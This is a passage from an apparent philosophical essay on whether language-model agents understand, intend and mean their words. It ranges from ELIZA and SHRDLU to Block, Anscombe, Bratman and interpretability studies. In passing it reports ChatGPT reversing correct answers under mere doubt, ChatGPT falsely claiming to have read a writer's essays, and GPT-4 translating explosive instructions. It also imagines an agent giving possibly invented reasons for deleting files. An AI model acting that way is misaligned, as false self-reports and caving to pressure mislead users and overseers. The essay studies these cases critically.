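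Some refinements made the replies better than this suggests. The program ranked keywords, so "everybody" outranked "I", and a user who typed "I know everybody laughed at me" could get the question "Who in particular are you thinking of". It also stored some sentences containing "my" and used them later, when a message had no keyword. At the end of the published conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend who made the user come to the session, whom the user had mentioned a dozen messages earlier. ELIZA made this shrewd-looking connection only because "Bullies" contained no keyword.

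ELIZA could even respond to a challenge. In the published script, most questions beginning with "why" lead to a list of stock replies, starting with "WHY DO YOU ASK". So ELIZA would have given a fitting answer to "Why did you do that", but it would have given the same answer whatever it had just done.

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies, "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, so the appearance of understanding comes from the patient. Some people who used ELIZA were very hard to convince that it wasn't human. Weizenbaum thought the proper test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it was told, not whether it could keep a conversation going. Someone who hears a man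 say he isn't married and later mention his wife can infer that he may be widowed or divorced. ELIZA couldn't make that inference because it threw away nearly everything the user typed.

He also noted that ELIZA was largely designed to hide its lack of understanding, whereas a program meant to get useful information from people would have to reveal what it had failed to understand. A real clarification request reveals a gap that the answer should fill, but ELIZA's questions worked equally well whatever the user said next.

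SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd finished about five years later, controlled a simulated robot arm that moved toy blocks and pyramids around a table. The user typed commands and questions and watched the table on a screen. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) reports that SHRDLU could discuss its plans and actions, and that it asked for clarification when context and physical knowledge did not make a sentence clear. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) includes a sample dialogue in which SHRDLU does both.

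When the user types "grasp the pyramid" in a scene with three pyramids, the program prints "I DON'T UNDERSTAND WHICH PYRAMID YOU MEAN", a statement that invites the user to be more specific. Later, when the user asks how many things are "on top of" green cubes, the program asks whether this means directly on the surface or anywhere on top. One line earlier, it had obeyed a command containing the same phrase without asking, because the context settled the meaning. Elsewhere, the program found two things that "it" could refer to, said which one it was assuming and went ahead. So whether it asked depended on whether the situation left the meaning in doubt, although Winograd had written the two readings of "on top of" into its dictionary in advance.

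Its explanations also had a definite source. To carry out a command, the program broke it into goals and subgoals, and it kept parts of the resulting tree in memory. The user asked when it had picked up a certain pyramid and then kept asking why. It answered that it did so "TO GET RID OF IT", then "TO CLEAN OFF THE RED CUBE", then to put that cube on a green one, then to build a stack, and finally "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO." Each question took it one step up the tree, and the user's command was at the top.

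The best reply in the SHRDLU dialogue may be a refusal. When the user asks "why did you drop it?" about a block the arm had never dropped, SHRDLU finds no such event in its memory and prints "I CAN'T EXPLAIN A NON-EXISTENT EVENT." ELIZA would have printed "WHY DO YOU ASK" or the next reply on its list.

SHRDLU had a model of its table, a record of what it had done there and why, and procedures for working out consequences from both. When a block's position changed, its answers, plans and questions changed too. For this table, that meets the definition of functional understanding. That understanding didn't extend beyond the table, and it was incomplete even there. Asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, the program answered that it didn't know, because it found no example in the scene and couldn't inspect its own procedures. Asked to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed. When the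 user announced "the blue pyramid is mine", it stored this as a fact and could then answer questions about what the user owned, but it had no information about why anybody would want to own a pyramid or mind losing one.

Winograd warned that a program's output can be deceptive, citing ELIZA, which impressed people because its author had restricted it so carefully. Winograd had restricted SHRDLU too, and later recalled working through its published dialogue line by line. He said that a question from outside that dialogue might not get an answer. Even so, SHRDLU's answers depended on the blocks it was asked about, whereas ELIZA's replies to a user who mentioned her boyfriend did not depend on any facts about him.

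Weizenbaum (1967) argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that the purpose of a conversation determines how much understanding is adequate, and that neither people nor machines ever understand absolutely. ELIZA may have been adequate for someone who wanted to talk about a bad week, but a user whose files are disappearing needs something closer to SHRDLU that can handle a much larger world than blocks on a table.

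### Getting language right and putting it to use

ELIZA borrowed most of its grammar from the user, and SHRDLU used a large grammar that Winograd wrote by hand. A language model learns grammar from text, and learns it so well that readers can no longer tell from its sentences how much it understands. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) separates two abilities that people usually hear together. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, including how words combine into sentences and what they contribute to a sentence's meaning. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, a grasp of the situation and a sense of what other people have in mind.

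The case for the distinction comes from the human brain. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences. It doesn't respond when they do arithmetic, follow computer code or think about someone's state of mind. Damage from strokes and degenerative diseases provides further evidence. People with global aphasia lose nearly all their ability to speak and understand language, and may be left with a handful of words. Some of them can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect and manage complicated social situations.

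Aphasia shows that a person can think without much language. For the interrupted agent, we need to know about the reverse, language without the thinking that usually goes with it, which Mahowald and colleagues mention more briefly. People with semantic dementia can go on speaking while losing their knowledge of the world. They may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when tested with pictures. So fluent speech can outlast some of the knowledge it normally expresses. But these people learned language while they still had that knowledge, and they have lost only part of their understanding. Their case can't show that a system could learn to converse without ever having understood anything.

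*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) raises a related objection, that separate mechanisms in an adult brain don't imply that language and thought develop separately. Language may also shape thinking in ways that the tests given to people with aphasia don't measure. Mahowald and colleagues themselves report some evidence of this kind, that children who get access to language late also develop social reasoning late. They accept that a model could in principle acquire much functional competence from text, because text carries so much information about the world. A model also doesn't have to separate formal and functional competence as a brain does. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) treats whether models do so as an open question, and suggests that if they don't, new architectures or training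 methods may be necessary to separate the two.

Explaining and asking each need both formal and functional competence. Phrasing the agent's question about signed reports in good English takes formal competence. Knowing that there are signed reports, that they haven't been deleted yet and that this user might care about them takes functional competence, as does understanding what the user meant. "Why are you deleting those?" can be a request for information, a complaint or an order to stop. Mahowald and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the single word "Water!", which has the same grammar but a different meaning depending on whether the speaker is dying of thirst, a hiker who has spotted a hidden stream or an impatient diner.

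A language model can use a grammatical form correctly and still miss what it implies. Mahowald and colleagues describe models that handled the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly but had trouble inferring that if the syntax is better, the semantics must be better too. An agent could make the same kind of mistake with a clarification request by asking, in natural wording, whether to keep signed reports and then doing the same thing whatever the answer.

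Mahowald and colleagues describe models up to early 2024 as having near-human formal competence in English and patchy functional competence. Parts of this picture are now badly out of date, most clearly the arithmetic. They cite GPT-3's failures at adding three-digit numbers and GPT-4's failures with larger ones, but current models solve problems that professional mathematicians find difficult. Newer models also do much better on stories about false beliefs, in which one character moves an object while another is out of the room. Mahowald and colleagues reported that simple controls, such as telling the absent character where the object was, had pushed a model's score below chance. Controls are still needed because the standard stories appear throughout the training text. Their example of poor situation tracking is a text that denies Arthur owns a dog and then describes the dog. That mistake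 would be surprising from a strong model today, although an agent can still lose track of things over a long task.

The distinction doesn't depend on those results, however. Mahowald and colleagues were mostly assessing models without tools, and argued that predicting words teaches a model the form of language more reliably than its use. They noted that developers were already turning to more specialised training and outside modules for that reason. The interrupted agent has had both, so the old failures are weak evidence about it. But they do show that a system can be fluent without being competent in a situation, as happened in systems that many people found convincing to talk to.

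### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block tried to show that conversation can come apart from intelligence completely. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagines a machine that contains every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When the user types a first message, the machine searches for all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the second line. When the user replies, it searches for conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. The argument runs as follows:

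1. On the view that Block attacks, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.
2. Only finitely many messages can be typed in an hour, so there are only finitely many sensible conversations of that length, and people could in principle write them all down.
3. A machine that searched this list would respond sensibly to whatever anyone typed.
4. The machine would have no intelligence, because it only matches strings of letters. Any intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote the list.
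5. So the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its responses.

Block's argument is in one way better than the Chinese room, because it specifies the whole process and leaves no hidden part where understanding could be. Searle left the rulebook vague and asked us to judge by the man's ignorance. It seems more reasonable to accept that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behavior than to reject the fourth premise. Rejecting it by defining anything that behaves this well as intelligent would mean calling a very long list intelligent.

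One objection to the third premise is that Block's list is so large that nobody could ever build the machine. The computer scientist Hector Levesque illustrates the problem with a simpler task in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009). A man who can't add sits in a "summation room". People pass him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he looks up the totals in a book. Each number can take 10¹⁰ values (counting leading zeros), so there are (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ possible lists, and the book needs an entry for each. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even with one entry written on every atom, the book would need 10¹²⁰ universes.

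A much shorter book would work if it listed the hundred sums of two single digits and explained how to work from right to left and carry. But a man who memorised and followed that book would have learned to add. Levesque argues that any book small enough to exist would teach the skill, so it is a mistake to infer anything about real systems from an imaginary book that doesn't. Choi answers Searle in a similar way by comparing multiplication tables with a general method, a comparison that relies on the same arithmetic.

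The number of possible conversations grows just as fast. Suppose, very conservatively, that a user always has 1,000 sensible things to type next. After 27 messages there are 1,000²⁷ = 10⁸¹ possible histories, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For an agent, the state of the folder adds more possibilities. Three hundred reports, each either deleted or not, can be in 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰, before anyone has typed a word. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argues that the laws of physics limit a memorising machine to very short conversations, partly because signals take time to cross a machine that large.

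Block expected this objection and answered that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is a good answer if the dispute is about what intelligence is, because a definition has to hold for imaginary cases too. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a real conversation is evidence of. In the actual universe, a system that keeps replying sensibly to things nobody anticipated isn't looking up its replies in a table of conversations, and an observer can know that without examining its internals.

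This rules out only pure storage. ELIZA fitted easily into a 1960s computer, yet its short, general rule for "I am" sentences covers an unlimited number of them and requires no knowledge of anything that might come after "I am". (Choi's measure of intelligence counts only "independent" outputs, which presumably excludes cases like this, since ELIZA would otherwise score very high.) A system might produce an impressive conversation by combining millions of rules, each somewhat better than ELIZA's but none about files or people's wishes.

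How far shallow rules can go depends on the task. A sum has one right answer, and it's hard to see how a shallow rule could keep getting it right. Many replies to "Why are you deleting those?" would pass, because an observer who can't see the log will accept any that sounds reasonable. So the size argument is stronger when somebody can check the replies. If the agent correctly names the four reports it has already deleted, from a folder nobody has described before, it can't have stored that answer in advance or got it from a template that would suit any folder. But its explanation that it wanted to free up space could have come from such a template.

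### Imitation of people who understand

A more pressing worry is that a language model's training could have produced a system that reproduces the outward signs of understanding because people look for them. The text the model learned from is full of people who had real reasons, explained them and asked about things they needed to know. Developers then rewarded the model for explanations and questions that people liked.

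Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) thinking of such a system as playing a character. The preceding text sets up the character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model continues as that character would. They illustrate this with twenty questions, in which the system says it has thought of an object and answers the user's questions about it. If the user asks at the end what the object was and then has the system regenerate its answer, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. A person playing fairly would have picked one object at the start. The system seems to have kept open every character who could have given those replies, each with a different object in mind.

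The user who interrupted the file-deleting agent could also try regenerating its explanation. If the agent first says it was freeing up space, and on a second attempt at the same turn says it was tidying up for an audit, then at least one explanation is just what a conscientious assistant might have said and has no connection with why the files were deleted. The regenerated answers should still agree on which files are gone, because the record contains the commands.

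The role-play account holds that we should not take the assistant's remarks about itself at face value, but it does not imply that the system understands nothing. It leaves open how much the system must work out in order to play its part. An actor with a script can play a surgeon without knowing any surgery, but an actor who had to improvise with a real patient would quickly go wrong without knowing some medicine. Shanahan and colleagues also point out that a role-playing system with tools can do real harm. If it deletes a user's contracts, the loss is the same whether or not it was playing a role.

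Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober make a sharper argument, about consciousness, in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2024). They start from mimicry in nature, where one species comes to resemble another because some third creature reacts to the resemblance. They argue that if designers or selection copied an outward feature from things in which it indicates consciousness, the feature is no longer good evidence of consciousness in the copy. When a person says "I'm so sorry to hear that", we normally learn something about what the person feels. A language model produces the same words because people produce them, and that explanation works whether or not the model feels anything. The argument doesn't rule out that a mimic could be conscious.

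The viceroy butterfly shows why that caution is sensible. Textbooks long described it as a tasty mimic that escaped birds by looking like the foul-tasting monarch. In 1991 David Ritland and Lincoln Brower removed the wings and offered the bodies to birds, which disliked viceroys about as much as monarchs. The wing pattern had been poor evidence that viceroys tasted bad, but they did, and the researchers discovered this by testing the taste without the pattern.

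The mimicry argument loses some of its force when it is applied to understanding. Many philosophers think a system could copy every outward sign of consciousness without being conscious. But functional understanding consists in what a system infers and does, so a system that perfectly imitated a careful assistant, in every folder and after every change of facts, would have functional understanding of those situations, just as a system that imitated a person adding and always got the right total could add. The training text can't contain the right response to this folder, with these files and this user's odd rule about what counts as signed. To respond as a competent person would, the system has to get from the facts in front of it to what such a person would do about them, and it's hard to see how doing that reliably could be anything other than a kind of reasoning.

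The weak point in this reply is the word "reliably". Training rewards whatever lowers the penalty on the text or pleases the people who judge the responses, which isn't the same as rewarding perfect imitation. A rater can easily tell whether an explanation is clear and a question is polite, but usually can't tell whether the explanation is true of the system that gave it. If developers also reward the agent for finishing jobs correctly, say by checking afterwards that the right files remain, that part of the imitation can't be merely superficial. The agent's handling of the files should therefore improve for different reasons from its account of itself, and possibly at a different rate.

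### Who repaired the conversation with ChatGPT?

Misunderstandings are a natural place to look for the difference. When two people talk, each reply shows how the speaker interpreted the previous remark, so the other person can correct a misunderstanding ("No, I meant the bottle"), which is called repair. In *Performance without understanding*, Pütz and Esposito (2024) tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT in dialogues that needed repair. They conclude that the chatbot could take part in repair without grasping what it was about, because the user did the understanding for both of them. Weizenbaum wrote something similar about ELIZA's patients, though ChatGPT's replies are far richer than ELIZA's.

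In the main example, the user types, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." ChatGPT assumes that the violin broke and doesn't ask. Pütz and Esposito then try different follow-up messages. When the user says that it was the bottle, the chatbot apologises for the misunderstanding and retells the event accurately. When the user mentions only the small pieces of glass, it switches to the bottle without mentioning that it had said something else before. When the user says that "the other thing" broke, it apologises again but now says that the bottle was dropped, which contradicts the first message. Pütz and Esposito conclude from this sensitivity to wording that the successful repair was correct by accident.

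That goes further than the evidence. A system that usually follows a correction but garbles it under one wording may have a partial ability, and people garble stories too. Pütz and Esposito present three dialogues as illustrations of a theory. They don't report how often each outcome occurred or compare the chatbot with people. One of their examples even slightly weakens their case, because a sensible person might have answered as the chatbot did. A user asks how tall "Mandi" is after mentioning "Mandy", and the chatbot treats the two as the same person. Then a user asks about "Sara" after mentioning "Zara", and it replies that it has no information about Sara. Pütz and Esposito point out that it never asks which reading is right. But the first message also misspells "Charles", so a typing error is the likelier explanation for Mandi and Mandy, whereas Sara and Zara are both ordinary names.

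Their last example is harder to excuse. The user asks whether 9791 is a prime number. It is, but ChatGPT says it isn't, because 97 × 101 = 9797, which is a different number. The user asks, "Are you sure?", and ChatGPT apologises and says that 9791 is prime. The user asks whether it is sure now, and it apologises again and returns to its original answer, with the same irrelevant multiplication. Each time, the user offers no argument, only a hint of doubt, and ChatGPT produces what usually follows such a hint, an apology and a different answer. All three replies are courteous and responsive, but they don't help the user find out whether 9791 is prime.

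Several of the conditions behind these dialogues have since changed. GPT-3.5 replied at once, whereas many current models write out reasoning first, which gives them a chance to notice that "it" could be the bottle or that 9797 is the wrong number. An agent with tools can run a short program that tries every possible divisor of 9791 and add the result to its record. If the user later asks "Are you sure?", the agent can refer to that result instead of relying only on its previous answer. In products such as Claude Code, asking the user a question is now a separate action, and developers have begun to train models to ask when a request is unclear.

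As in the exchanges Pütz and Esposito describe, the model still has only the written record of the conversation, including its own mistakes, from which to work out what the user is correcting. A present-day agent that apologises for a misunderstanding has done no more than GPT-3.5 did in the violin example. An agent that asks a good question has done better, since GPT-3.5 didn't ask what the user meant. But GPT-3.5 also failed at a later step. After the user corrected it, it drew the wrong conclusion about what had happened. In the case of the old reports, the equivalent step is the next command the agent runs.

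## Can a language model have an intention to report?

When the agent tells the user that it was freeing up space, the statement can be true only if the agent had that intention. Its question about signed reports involves a different kind of intention. People who ask a question mean something by their words and intend to communicate it. An agent could have one kind of intention without the other. For example, a chess program might have the goal of winning without meaning anything by the moves it prints.

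### The right kind of "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe starts with the kind of question the user typed. She argues that an action is intentional if we can ask "Why?" about it in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. If someone is asked "Why did you jump?", the answer "To reach the shelf" gives a reason, while "A noise startled me" gives only a cause. A person can also reject the question by saying "I didn't know I was doing that." So the same action can be intentional under one description and not under another. If the agent deletes a contract without registering that it was the only copy, it may have intentionally deleted an old file, but it didn't intentionally delete the only copy.

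An answer in the right form isn't enough, since even ELIZA had replies to "why". Anscombe adds that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. She imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if both say butter and the man bought margarine, his mistake was in what he bought, while the detective's was in what he wrote.

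The agent's explanation after the interruption looks like the detective's list, because the model writes it from the record. A plan written before the first command is closer to a shopping list. If the agent then deletes files that don't fit the plan, the error is in the deletions. Experiments are needed to determine whether the later explanation draws on anything besides the record.

Failing Anscombe's test wouldn't prove that the agent had no intention, because philosophers dispute the test. Donald Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He doesn't know whether all ten are coming through, but if they are, he is making them intentionally. An agent might likewise act intentionally without knowing exactly what it was doing.

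### What a commitment would do

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) describes what intentions do before and during an action. People have little time to think, so they settle some matters early and build on those decisions. An intention is stable, so people don't reconsider it without a good reason. Unlike a wish, it also rules out options that conflict with it. A person can wish to spend Saturday both at the beach and at the office, but can't sensibly intend to do both. Finally, an intention prompts reasoning about means, because someone who intends to be in Paris on Friday has to work out how to get there.

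Each role suggests a check on the agent. To test stability, the user could ask an unrelated question mid-task. An agent that intends to free up space should answer it and return to the reports, although it should drop the plan if the user installs a bigger disk. To test whether the intention rules anything out, an observer could check how the agent handles backups. It shouldn't back up every report to another folder on the same disk before deleting it, because the copies would take up all the space again. The check on means works best if the delete command only moves files to a bin, where they still take up disk space. An agent that intends to free up space should notice that the amount of free space hasn't changed and empty the bin, whereas one that is only imitating a tidy-up would stop after deleting the reports.

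Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, doubt that chatbots have commitments of this kind. They argue that developers optimise these systems to produce text that scores well on a model of human preferences, and that choosing the best-scoring text needn't commit a system to any outcome. But in the usual setup, the preference model is used only to adjust the weights during training, not while the agent is working. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for reproduction and produced creatures that make plans. A system's origin therefore doesn't settle whether it has commitments now, so the checks are still worth running.

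### Is the talk of goals only convenient?

Dennett ties goals to successful prediction, so he would say that an agent that passed enough checks like these had the intention, and that there is no further fact to look for. We can predict a system from the laws of physics, or from what somebody designed it to do. We can also take what he calls the intentional stance, working out what the system ought to believe and want and expecting it to act accordingly. When we play against a chess program, this is the only practical way to predict its moves.

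Dennett argues that the intentional stance picks out real patterns, in answer to critics who complain that such talk is merely convenient, like saying that the printer hates Mondays. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for shares. "It is freeing up space" similarly covers many different sequences of commands. Unlike "the printer hates Mondays", it also leads us to expect that the agent will try another command if one fails.

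Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a list, would also have intentions on this view, and many philosophers think this refutes the view. A more practical difficulty with real agents is that several goals may predict the same behaviour. An agent that wanted to tidy the folder would delete the same reports as one that wanted to free up space. An observer could tell them apart only by changing the situation.

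### A definition that can be tested

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a definition. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he wouldn't want to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed regardless.

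With small simplifications, the formal condition is

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_Y(π|W)]

π is the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the agent follows, and π̂ is another policy it could have followed. U is utility, a number for how good the result is by the agent's own standards, and E is its expected value. Y is a set of outcomes. The subscript on the right means that in a set of circumstances W, the outcomes in Y take the values they would have had under π, whatever the agent does. A further condition excludes side effects by requiring that no smaller Y or W satisfy the inequality.

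Suppose the agent values free space at 10 and subtracts 2 for the work of deleting. Deleting the reports is then worth 8, and leaving them alone is worth 0. If the space were going to be free anyway, leaving the reports alone would be worth 10. That is at least as much as the 8 from deleting them, so the agent intended to free up space. The deletions also shorten the list of files, which the agent doesn't value. If the list were going to be shorter anyway, leaving the reports alone would still be worth 0, so shortening the list was a side effect.

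Now suppose the agent also values a tidy folder at 5, which makes deleting the reports worth 13. If only the free space is guaranteed, leaving them alone is worth 10, so the agent should still delete them. If both outcomes are guaranteed, leaving them alone is worth 15, so by the definition the agent intended both. If an agent keeps deleting after a tester gives it a bigger disk, free space alone doesn't explain the deletions, but it may have been one of two reasons.

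Observers rarely know an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition, which checks whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is already guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always makes the best choice, however the situation changes, and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. They then tested GPT-4 by telling it to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed when the user's message already suggested a banana, but kept hinting when the message suggested an apple.

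In another trial by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The old-reports test has the same weakness. "There's plenty of space now" might stop the agent because it sounds like a hint to stop. An observer could control for this by mentioning something that sounds just as much like a hint but has nothing to do with space, such as the folder's new name.

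These trials are demonstrations on an old model. The definition also covers only the intention with which an agent acts. When the agent says it will keep the signed reports, it states an intention for the future, and Bratman's checks fit that kind of intention better.

### Planning a rhyme

None of these tests shows whether anything inside the model represents a goal before it acts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a representation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models, while it wrote rhyming couplets (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line had to make sense as well as rhyme. The team had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

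They found instead that features for "rabbit" and "habit" (patterns of internal activity that stand for those words) were active at the end of the first line, before the model began writing the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they put in "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The words leading up to the ending changed too, so the features helped determine what the model wrote.

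This closely resembles one of Bratman's roles, since the model chose the earlier words as means to the ending. The other two roles are harder to find. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model has several possible rhymes available before it starts the line, but an intention should already have ruled out the alternatives. The plan also has to last for only one line of verse. And it is a plan to produce a word. Representing the word "rabbit" is much less than representing a state of the world to bring about, such as a disk with room on it.

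Later work suggests that such planning is common but often shallow. *What's the plan?* (2026) separates forward planning, in which an internal representation of the goal word helps to produce that word, from backward planning, in which the model picks earlier words that make the goal word more likely. It reports that steering internal activity altered both kinds of planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion weights. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found weaker evidence of planning. In the larger Qwen-3 models it covers, with 8 to 14 billion weights, steering the rhyme features changed the rhyme and some of the words before it. But a test that removed the last word and had the model predict it from the rest of the line suggested that strong backward planning was missing. These models also weren't very good at rhyming, and the one with 14 billion weights succeeded only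 about 60% of the time.

Researchers can also mistake a trace of a plan for the plan itself, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies two standards. An internal state is compatible with planning if an observer can read the coming rhyme from it. It is a causally active site of planning only if replacing it with the state from a run heading for a different rhyme makes the output end on that rhyme. An observer who could read "free up space" from the agent's internal activity would also need the stricter test, because the phrase could be readable there without affecting which files the agent deletes.

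### Meaning a question by one's words

Paul Grice argued in 1957 that meaning something by one's words consists in having certain intentions towards an audience. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* describes three. The speaker intends the hearer to form some belief or response, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief or response partly because of that recognition. Someone who shouts "Fire!" to clear a theatre has all three intentions, while someone who shouts it because of a nervous tic has none, even if everybody leaves. To mean its question in Grice's sense, the agent would have to intend the user to tell it about the signed reports partly because she recognises that it intends her to.

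Grice's analysis is demanding even for people. Leighton points out that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates well enough, but probably has no intentions about whether anyone recognises her intentions. An agent that didn't satisfy Grice's analysis could still be communicating as the child does. But the child wants the cookie, whereas it isn't clear what the agent wants.

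Searle's conditions for questions, in *Speech Acts* (1969), are easier to apply. The asker doesn't know the answer and wants to know it, it isn't obvious that the hearer would supply it without being asked, and the words count as an attempt to get it. (Exam questions differ because the teacher knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student does.) An agent that has just listed the folder and seen that no report is signed fails the first condition if it then asks whether one is.

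Whether the agent wants the information depends on what "wanting" means. In a functional sense, it wants to know about the signed reports if it asks because the answer would change what it does. ELIZA wanted nothing in this sense, because it had no use for what people told it. When a rule triggers a permission prompt, the harness uses the answer, but the person who wants to know is whoever wrote the rule.

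Searle counts an insincere question as a question. Someone who asks how you are without caring has still asked. So even if the agent wants nothing, its words might be a real question, provided they mean anything.

### Do the words mean anything without an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models lack the intentions a speaker needs for words to have literal meaning on a particular occasion. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," believing it's the animal, but everyone else can see a cricket bat and takes her to mean that. What she said still seems false, so her intention must have helped to settle which kind of bat her sentence was about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else in another language.

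They don't require speakers to think about their intentions. An implicit intention is enough, which they explain as a connection between an internal representation and what the speaker says. Whether a model has such intentions then seems to be an empirical question, but they try to settle it by reasoning from how models work. They argue that nothing inside a model could favour one meaning of "bat", because the model stores the word as the same vector whichever kind of bat is in question. But the model only starts with that vector. The network then adjusts it to the sentence, so the two kinds of bat can end up with different vectors.

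Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument. Imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and word patterns as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. So, they argue, models respond to statistical patterns, not to whether anyone could understand the text. But identical weights don't prove that the outputs are meaningless. On externalist theories of meaning, two speakers with identical internal states can mean different things because their words have different histories.

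Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen rely on such a theory. In a version of their example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. When she repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can acquire names from its training text in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. If someone hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark, they aren't talking about the emperor when they use it for their pet.

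Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever drop even that requirement. In 2021, they proposed that a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received with that word in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that whenever a model told a man named Muhammad his credit score, it might then be referring to a famous boxer with the same name. The proposal also needs extending to cover the old reports, since the model got the names of this user's files from the record of the job, not from its training. More recently, Cappelen and Dever have gone much further, defending what they call the "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that this doesn't explain what a communicative intention would be if ChatGPT had one.

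Stone and Stojnić think that chatbots' words have meaning even though chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, so they reject the assumption that meaning requires such intentions. In one of their examples, a doctor accidentally texts a nurse a message meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm," and the nurse gives a patient a test. The nurse can fairly say that she followed his instructions, so words can mean something the speaker never intended to tell that hearer. But the doctor did intend to tell somebody something, so slips of the tongue are better evidence. Someone who intends to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat", and "bat" is still an English word with its usual meaning, although the speaker didn't intend to use it. In their view, it is that word because of the process that selected it and the history connecting it to other people's use of it. A language model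 has such a connection with English, unlike an ant that happens to trace the letters "bat" in sand.

This is more convincing than the view that the outputs mean nothing, partly because it explains how a chatbot can say something false. Stone and Stojnić describe a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked whether it was really reading them. It replied, "I am actually reading them—every word", and credited her with lines she hadn't written. The reply was false because ChatGPT hadn't read the essays, and a meaningless string can't be false. The agent's claim to have been freeing up space can be false in the same way, even if the agent intended to communicate nothing.

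Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the user only pretends the claim has a meaning. They accept that she can still learn from it, because treating model outputs as if a competent speaker had produced them often leads to true beliefs. Whether or not they are right, she could read "unchanged for a year" in the ordinary way and compare it with the commands. Their view would matter more if she asked whether "signed" had meant signed by her or by anyone. They would say that if the agent had no intention, there is no fact about which it meant.

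### Cooperation and respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that language models can make assertions, and gives a moral reason. The argument uses "assertion" for the way people pass on knowledge by giving their word in a cooperative conversation. It runs as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker has discursive respect for the other person, which is a disposition to give proper weight to that person's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly.
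2. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who receives such respect owes it in return, because taking the benefit without returning it is unfair.
3. We don't owe discursive respect to present language models. Walking away while a person is in the middle of a sentence calls for an apology, but closing the tab on a chatbot doesn't.
4. So these models don't have discursive respect for us, and they aren't cooperative speakers.
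5. Assertion requires the ability to speak cooperatively, so they can't make assertions.

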